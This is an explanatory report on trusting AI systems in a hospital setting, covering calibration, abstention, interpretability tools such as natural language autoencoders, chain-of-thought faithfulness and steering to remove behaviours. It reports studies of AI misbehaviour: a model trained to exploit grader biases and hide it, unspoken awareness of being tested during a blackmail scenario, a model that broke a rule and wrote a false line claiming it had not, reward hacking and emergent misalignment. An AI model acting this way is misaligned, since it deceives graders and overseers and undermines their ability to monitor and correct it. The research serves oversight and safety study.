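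Hybrid systems avoid one weakness of confidence scores, because a pharmacist can see from the rule why it applies to a prescription. If she also judges the rule medically sound, she gains intrinsic trust in it. But she learns nothing new about the neural network. The cases left to the network may be the harder ones, so its accuracy on them could be well below its overall accuracy. The hospital should measure it separately on those cases.

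### How well does a language model's confidence match its accuracy?

Engineers can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. They can read the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, if the supplier makes them available. They can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of the two replies. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with black-box access.

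ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated percentages. They gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They marked the models with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25 per cent can expect a score of 0.1875.

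Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, so each score should be compared with what a constant estimate would have earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly and would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent every time. Its actual score was better, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer was right only 70.5 per cent of the time, and a constant estimate would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence added more information than Gemini's did. Some of this separation may be between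 types of question, since a calculation is obviously easier to get right than the colour of an unseen kiosk.

### When models decline to answer

A language model can also abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of them from OpenAI, argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

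In one test, a model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 in every 100 questions, while its correct answers fell from 49 to 42. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, fell from about 47 to 25 per cent. This is a large improvement from outputs alone, but it still leaves many wrong answers among those the model gives.

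The researchers also told models how many points they would earn for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often when abstaining earned more points. Yet when an abstention earned 0.75 or 0.9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

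There is some evidence that language models abstain more often when they are less confident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a calibrated measure of GPT-4o's confidence predicted when the model would abstain, with an effect about ten times larger than that of other predictors, such as question difficulty.

People can easily change how often a model abstains without making its abstentions more informative. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. Telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the required probability of being right from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A hospital whose assistant abstained often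 would still have to measure the error rate of the remaining answers to know whether they were safe.

Training a model to reason at length can also make it worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer definitively, such as questions that rest on a false premise. Further training for reasoning reduced their ability to abstain by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science.

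### Does confidence survive a change of conditions?

A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Terven and colleagues calibrated the true-or-false score of the language model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then accepted only answers with an estimated probability of being correct above 65 per cent, so fewer than 35 per cent of the accepted answers should have been wrong. With this threshold, 23.0 per cent of accepted answers were wrong on new TriviaQA questions, but 63.2 per cent were wrong on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

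The researchers also trained a separate version of the model to judge whether an answer was correct. At the same threshold, this better score reduced the error rate to 16.2 per cent on TriviaQA and 45.7 per cent on NQ-Open, but didn't close the gap. The real error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the automatic marking accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting the marks on the reviewed answers didn't change the main result. The researchers still could not show that, on NQ-Open, the improved system did better than never answering.

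Rejecting low-confidence cases also works less well for image models when their inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images increasingly degraded by cloud, blur and similar effects. On clean images, rejecting the 10 per cent of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy. Under severe degradation the benefit disappeared, and for the most overconfident models, rejecting these cases lowered accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examined several kinds of shift in the data, including cancer images from a different hospital, and found that selective prediction fell further short of the ideal as the shift grew.

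Some methods work better than others on inputs unlike those used to calibrate or train them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from the agreement between a model's answers. When the researchers calibrated the method in some languages and tested it in others, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for the model's raw word probabilities. However, the method's statistical guarantee no longer applied after the change of language. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems and found that the improvement in calibration partly carried over to general questions, though some miscalibration remained.

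The hospital cannot rely on the score to reveal a shift. If the checker makes confident errors on the children's ward, those verdicts pass the threshold and never reach the pharmacist. She would have to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts from that ward, and 100 checks without an error would put their error rate below about 3 per cent. The hospital can also send her every case from a new ward, whatever its score, until it has such a sample.

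Some of the missing information may be inside the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can represent internally whether a problem has a solution and still fail to abstain when it has none. A doctor reading the output would see only the answer, but someone with white-box access might detect that the model had represented the problem as unsolvable.

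## What can be read from inside a model, and is the reading true?

An engineer with white-box access can copy every activation in the hospital's assistant, but she cannot interpret a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into highlighted words, named concepts, diagrams or plain English. These tools offer partial transparency if their output is true. A false reading could be worse than none, because a doctor might rely on an answer that she would otherwise have checked.

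### Highlighted words and named concepts

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. In the simplest version, the score is the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the output F would change after a tiny change to one part of the input, xᵢ. The doctor then sees the highest-scoring words in colour.

Such highlights can expose a bad shortcut. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. A highlight on the tag instead of the animal would reveal this. But they cite work from 2018 in which researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers and some attribution methods still produced the same highlights, which therefore can't explain the model because they don't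 depend on what it has learned.

Even a method that passes this test shows only which parts of the input influenced the model's output. If it highlights the word "warfarin", the doctor doesn't know whether the model treated the drug as a danger or as a sign that the patient was old.

A concept bottleneck model makes one step readable by design. Engineers choose concepts such as "reduced kidney function" and train the network to estimate each one from the patient's notes. Only these estimates reach the final step, which decides whether to issue a warning. A doctor who spots a wrong estimate can correct it and see whether the warning changes. She still can't see how the network made the estimate, and a number labelled "reduced kidney function" may also carry other information that was useful in training, such as the patient's age. Engineers have to build a model this way from the start, so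 the method is little help with a general language model that a hospital has already bought.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody chose in advance. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation a, and the rebuilt version is a weighted sum of fixed directions d₁, d₂, and so on:

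â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The constant c is the same for every activation, and the strengths f are zero or positive. Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ). The first term is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Each direction is a feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. Researchers use so many because they suspect that activations represent more concepts than they have numbers, so a single neuron helps represent many concepts.

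This training doesn't require the features to make sense to people, so a person or another model has to name each one afterwards by looking for what the passages in which it is most active have in common. The usual test of a name is how well it predicts when the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test can't separate what a feature does from something that merely goes along with it. A feature labelled "kidney disease" might respond to the layout of a form that only the kidney ward uses, and the label would predict its activity well until the hospital changed the form.

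### The intervention standard

Researchers can test an explanation's stronger claim, that some internal state helps produce an answer, by altering that state and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld treat this test as the standard for other methods to meet, because it doesn't depend on the explanation being convincing.

In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the final answer. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the "Texas" feature had played a part in finding the original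 answer.

To draw the graph, the researchers trained a substitute with components they could see to imitate parts of the original model, so the graph describes the original only indirectly. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original, which makes the check partly independent of the substitute. Each graph also takes a lot of human work and covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same route for other towns.

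### Activation oracles

Language models are good at describing things, so researchers have also trained some, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. Engineers insert an activation where the oracle would normally receive a word, then ask a question such as "What language is this text in?" To train an oracle, they need activations for which they already know some answers. They might take one from a conversation in which someone told the model to work quantum mechanics into its next reply, and train the oracle to report that topic.

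Oracles have done well at finding planted secrets. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes models that other researchers had trained to conceal a particular word. A successful strategy was to read the activation at the start of the model's reply and look for concepts absent from the conversation.

Oracles can also invent answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, and it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. They suspect that a question makes such errors harder to spot, because it gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. They also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's test scores by about 10 per cent either way.

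### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at or with Anthropic, wanted descriptions that didn't depend on someone asking the right question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, has the same general design as a sparse autoencoder, but its code is a passage of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
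- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and produces a list of numbers ĥ, its best guess at the original activation.

The researchers first gave both copies a warm start. They had another Claude model summarise many text fragments, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.

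After that, they needed no more summaries. The verbaliser described new activations, the reconstructor tried to rebuild them, and the researchers trained both to reduce the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learned in the ordinary way, by correcting its errors. The verbaliser learned by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the original activation more closely. A penalty for straying too far from the warm start's style kept the text readable.

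The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored its input and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30 per cent of what the constant guess would give. The measure compares lists of numbers, so this does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are true.

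### What did the developers learn from the readings?

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from cases that the researchers checked in another way. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in one description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the results. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activation at that point, a technique called steering. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the altered couplets made little sense.

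In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the foreign language long before the answer began, and in the Russian example even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

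In a third case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and was relying on that result. An attribution graph supported this interpretation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Researchers had taught this version of Haiku 3.5 about a fictional study of 52 biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. AI agents with an NLA could trace such habits to their common cause without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them do so. The NLA had to read a layer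 just before the middle of the model. At a later layer, its output mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may behave better in a safety test than in real use if it recognises the test, so an auditor wants to know whether it has done so. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

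The researchers read 50 random positions in each of the model's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method also flagged two of 50 real programming conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

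Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the NLA measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use, rose when they steered the model towards representing a test, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, but warn against reading the percentages as the strength of a belief. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 positions were too few to cover a long response.

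Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief. A state that represented artificial wording or the typical layout of a benchmark would respond in the same way.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

The doubt about test awareness is part of a general objection to the reconstruction loss. A description can help the reconstructor find the right activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description might list the words a state is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and explain the state as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the state. If so, the score would be just as good if the explanation were false or missing.

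The developers might reply that changing one word of a description changed the model's behaviour in their experiments. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word only pointed the reconstructor to a different activation. The researchers learned what that activation did by adding it to the model and watching the output, which is an intervention and not a test of reconstruction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar objection on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. He took the NLA's descriptions of activations from 40 conversations and used the reconstructor to turn each competing account into an activation. The account whose activation was closer to the real one counted as the better account.

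The true account won all 320 comparisons when its rivals were accounts of other conversations, eight for each of the 40. Denamganaï then had another model write fluent rivals by making one, two or four claims false and changing almost nothing else. The true account won only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with these rivals (guessing would give 50). When a single claim was false, it won 60.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 47 to 73), which may be no better than chance.

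One of the rivals changed "trademark" to "copyright" in an account of a user's legal question. The geometry shows why the judge barely noticed changes of this size. The reconstructor already misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves its guess by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. For a right-angled triangle on a sphere,

cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ cos 22.06°,

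so the guess ends up only about 0.06 degrees further from the target. An account of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees.

This was a small experiment on one released NLA, with no human participants. The judge had an advantage over a human reader because it could compare each account with the real activation. All the falsified claims concerned the content of the conversation, so the result doesn't show how well an NLA describes a model's plans or beliefs. Denamganaï also had to make the generous assumption that the NLA's original description was true.

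### How much of a description is true?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims, with the highest rate for Qwen2.5-7B. One source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart, but the description gave three different names, all wrong.

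The same descriptions were still informative. One that names the wrong king, for example, can correctly show that the passage is about Korean royal history. A reader model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time, and correctly answered about 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the text's topic, tone and grammar.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. They therefore expected further training to reduce false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They propose training the reconstructor to model the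 whole range of activations that fit a description instead of making a single guess, which limited the increase in their tests. It isn't clear why the trends differed, but training for better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

The two copies may also develop a private code, in which a false phrase carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, saw this in all five runs of a toy experiment in which he knew every fact in advance. Full-sized NLAs show less sign of it. Anthropic found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, and Denamganaï's rewording test gave a similar result.

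Dingeto found a different weakness in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them. He considers this a lower limit, because his test can miss claims that do matter. Still, a good reconstruction score seems to reflect the gist of a passage, so a doctor could not rely on it to confirm that the assistant registered a penicillin allergy.

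### Do the readings help to predict behaviour?

A true explanation of why a model did something should help people predict what it would do in different circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original NLA research, based a test on this idea. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 attempts.

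The researchers then showed separate AI agents the original conversation and asked them to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, but none of these tools improved the predictions. Trying other agents, settings and instructions didn't help either.

The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This may explain why the same tools do better on model organisms. A planted secret appears as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary error is already in the prompt.

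Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the developers' case studies and found that, in each one, a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case that an NLA was needed to find the explanations, though it doesn't make the NLA readings false.

The test is limited to behaviour that people can explain by editing a prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need a tool that reads activations. The tools would be most useful for things like unspoken test awareness, where editing the prompt doesn't settle the question. Their failure on the easier problem suggests that they may also fail on the harder one, but doesn't prove it.

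### Can better training make the readings more truthful?

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed several parts of the method, working with the open model Qwen3-8B. The original NLA reads one layer at one position in the text, while theirs reads 28 layers at that position and a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions. In a short final stage of training, they also used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones.

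The improved NLA did better on most of the researchers' tests, and its checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The timing of the reward mattered, because applying it throughout training led the verbaliser to avoid errors by becoming vague. The judge could check only claims about the text itself and what was likely to come next. Claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised, so the reward did not directly make them more truthful.

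An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, so reading every position in a long transcript is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a stretch of text and had the NLA describe the average. This worked well for signals that lasted for some time, such as those present while a model was making up a record it had failed to find. It worked badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

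The new NLA was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which a doctor would want to know. With longer training, descriptions of how the model had solved a mathematics problem improved at first and then got worse, even though the reconstruction kept improving. But Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language or the period of a book more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly.

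The developers of the original NLA give advice that fits most of these findings. They recommend that people:

- read the descriptions for their themes and not for individual details;
- give more weight to a claim that recurs at several positions in the text;
- check claims about the input against the input;
- treat explanations of behaviour as hypotheses and confirm them with another method.

Šekrst and Geld object that the last step is hardest in the cases that matter most, since nobody already knows whether a production model is hiding something. They want reports to separate the words that identify a state from the words that explain what it does, and to include the rate of false claims. They also suggest a check that takes fairly little effort, in which an engineer edits the explanatory phrase and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are the same, the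 reconstruction score doesn't support the phrase. If they differ, she can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the phrase predicts.

### Written chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought without access to the model's activations. Each token the model produces can depend on all the text before it, so the written steps can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the answer can also depend on things that never appear in the text.

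In experiments from 2023 that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers cut a model's chain of reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so those answers had not depended on the altered steps. In other experiments, researchers added a biased hint to the prompt, and models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues investigated reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning. Anthropic's NLA research includes a more worrying example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line to the program saying that it had not. The NLA descriptions presented the line as an attempt to mislead the grader, which the model's own text never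 mentioned. The added line is plainly false, but the claim that the model meant to deceive rests on the NLA's reading.

Training can improve the accounts that models give of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own answers. The models' predictions improved considerably, even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. However, a second model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The first model had therefore probably learned about its own behaviour from the data, as an outsider could, rather than by examining its own workings.

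OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, usually from a model's written reasoning. It differs slightly from faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out many details and still reveal a plan to cheat. When monitorability falls, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

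### What does each view license?

The hospital can use these tools for different purposes, depending on how well their output has stood up to testing.

| View | Most relevant test | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The highlights change when engineers randomise the weights | A hypothesis about which words mattered |
| Concept bottleneck model | The output changes when a doctor corrects a concept | Trust in one answer, if she can check the concepts and the final step |
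| Sparse autoencoder | The label predicts when the feature is active | A hypothesis about what the model represents |
| Attribution graph with intervention | The answer changes as the graph predicts | Trust in one mechanism, for the kinds of input tested |
| Activation oracle | The oracle finds secrets that researchers planted | A hypothesis to test |
| Natural language autoencoder | The description is enough to rebuild most of the activation | A hypothesis to test, especially about themes |
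| Chain of thought | The answer changes when researchers alter the steps | Trust in one answer, if the reader can check the steps |

A chain of thought can support an answer even when it is unfaithful. Suppose the assistant recommends a lower dose and gives a calculation based on the patient's weight and kidney function. A pharmacist who checks the figures and the formula has good reason to accept the dose, whether or not the model arrived at it that way. But she hasn't learned how the assistant will calculate the next patient's dose, so she has to check that calculation too.

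Trust in a mechanism could save her some of this work, but it takes more evidence. Suppose an engineer reads NLA descriptions of the interaction checker and finds that they often mention poor kidney function just before a warning. She can change the kidney values in a set of test records and see whether the warnings change. If they do, the values affect the output. To test whether the checker uses them in a medically sensible way, she could look for the internal state that represents kidney function, alter it directly, and compare the resulting warnings with what a kidney specialist would expect. If the results agree across many patients and drugs, the hospital has some reason to trust this part of the checker on new but similar cases, at least until the supplier retrains the model.

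## Can one behaviour be removed and the rest kept?

The hospital can switch off the treatment suggestions because they are a separate function, but it can't do this with a tendency that affects everything the assistant does. For example, the assistant might tend to agree with whatever diagnosis the doctor mentions in her question. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it could distort the summaries as well as the treatment suggestions. If the supplier could remove this tendency without changing the rest of the model, the hospital would not have to reject the whole assistant because of one process it distrusts.

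The supplier would have to show that the edit had removed the habit and left the other behaviours unchanged. The hospital's test results predate the edit, so they apply to the edited model only if the tested functions stayed the same.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues demonstrated an early removal method called SHIFT. They used a small language model, Pythia-70M, to build a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore label every training example correctly by recognising gender alone, and nothing in the data showed that this was a mistake.

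The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features. They then estimated how much the classifier's success on a biography x depended on each feature:

effect of feature i = m(x with feature i set to zero) − m(x).

Here m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct profession, so a large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects from derivatives. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

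1. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less likely when it was off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier again on the same biased biographies.

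The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as a guess of "woman". A score of 50 per cent means the answers had no connection with gender.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
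|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features made the classifier better at its intended task, because its reliance on gender had caused many of its errors. After retraining, it did about as well overall as a classifier trained on unbiased data. Single neurons were much less useful. The researchers could make sense of almost none of them, and even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 to remove, the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2 per cent of the time.

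The classifier had only one task, so the edit could damage little else. A general assistant has many more behaviours to preserve. The autoencoders also missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect or remove a signal that the features don't include.

SHIFT also relies on someone to judge what is relevant. Gender is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, but a patient's sex can affect what drug dose they need. If a pharmacist removed every feature related to sex from the interaction checker, she might remove sound medical reasoning along with a bias.

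### Suppressing a harmful persona

Researchers have also tried removal on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's activations before and after the bad training and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen sharply. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

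The most powerful of the ten was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. To suppress it in a misaligned model, they subtracted a multiple of its direction d from the activation a at every token:

a′ = a − s·d.

Steering reduced misalignment in models that the researchers had trained on insecure code or various kinds of bad advice. They used the largest steering strength at which no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. That is a loose limit for a hospital, and it doesn't show that a steered model has kept its medical knowledge, because a coherent answer can still be wrong.

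Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Steering single features brought misaligned models almost back to their normal rate of misaligned answers. Steering the other way made normal models misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases. The effect therefore isn't limited to GPT-4o.

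One feature does not account for all the bad behaviour. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. A feature related to sarcasm did produce factual errors. An engineer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature might therefore stop the model from recommending illegal acts without correcting its factual errors.

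Retraining can similarly suppress a bad behaviour without removing its source. The researchers took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent on their main test. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code, because the health training had mostly suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour rather than the insecure coding that caused it.

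### Can the behaviour come back?

Engineers can try to prevent a behaviour during training instead of suppressing it afterwards. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty that blocks a fixed set of features at one layer, all linked to misalignment, while a model learns from bad examples. The method worked well when the model went through the training data once, but misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even with a strong penalty.

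One possible explanation was that the layers after the blocked one had learned to recover the behaviour. The researchers tested this by freezing the weights of layers 21 to 32, so that only the layers up to 20 could change. Misalignment still returned. They conclude that the earlier layers had probably learned another way to represent the behaviour, which the blocked features did not cover.

In the SHIFT experiment, retraining on the biased biographies did not restore the classifier's reliance on gender, so a removed behaviour doesn't always come back. But a hospital can't assume that a removal will survive the supplier's next update, so it would need to repeat its tests for the unwanted behaviour after each one.

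### Side effects on other behaviours

A feature may contribute to several behaviours, so changing it can affect all of them. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured this by steering models on one kind of behaviour and testing them on others. Normative judgement and social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. These side effects exceeded 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 per cent in the other models.

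The side effects were hard to predict. Suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests made its social behaviour worse, including its sycophancy. Steering that reduced made-up claims usually had few side effects, but one version caused large swings in two models' political views and implicit bias. Reducing one type of bias could make another worse.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) offers a way to record such effects systematically. The researchers first find how strongly they can steer each behaviour without spoiling the text. They then steer behaviour i at several strengths c, have a judge score behaviour j in the answers, and fit a straight line for each prompt:

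score of j ≈ constant + Mᵢⱼ × c.

The slope Mᵢⱼ measures how much steering behaviour i changes behaviour j. The researchers call the table of slopes for all pairs of behaviours a cross-effect matrix. An engineer who wanted to make the assistant less sycophantic could read along the row for sycophancy to see what else would change. The matrix can reveal only side effects that the test questions bring out. Questions about history, for example, would not reveal that a model had become careless with private data.

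### Automated mitigation of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested removal on a larger scale. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information, they gave five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small language model. The agents did not have to find the process that caused the behaviour, and most of their methods trained a model on data made partly from its own outputs.

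The researchers scored each method on between three and five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, its ordinary average would be 63 per cent, but its geometric mean would be 43 per cent.

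The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. These figures are probably a little high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. But for all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods made the models safer in nearly all tests with Petri, a program in which another AI model invents scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns with the model being tested.

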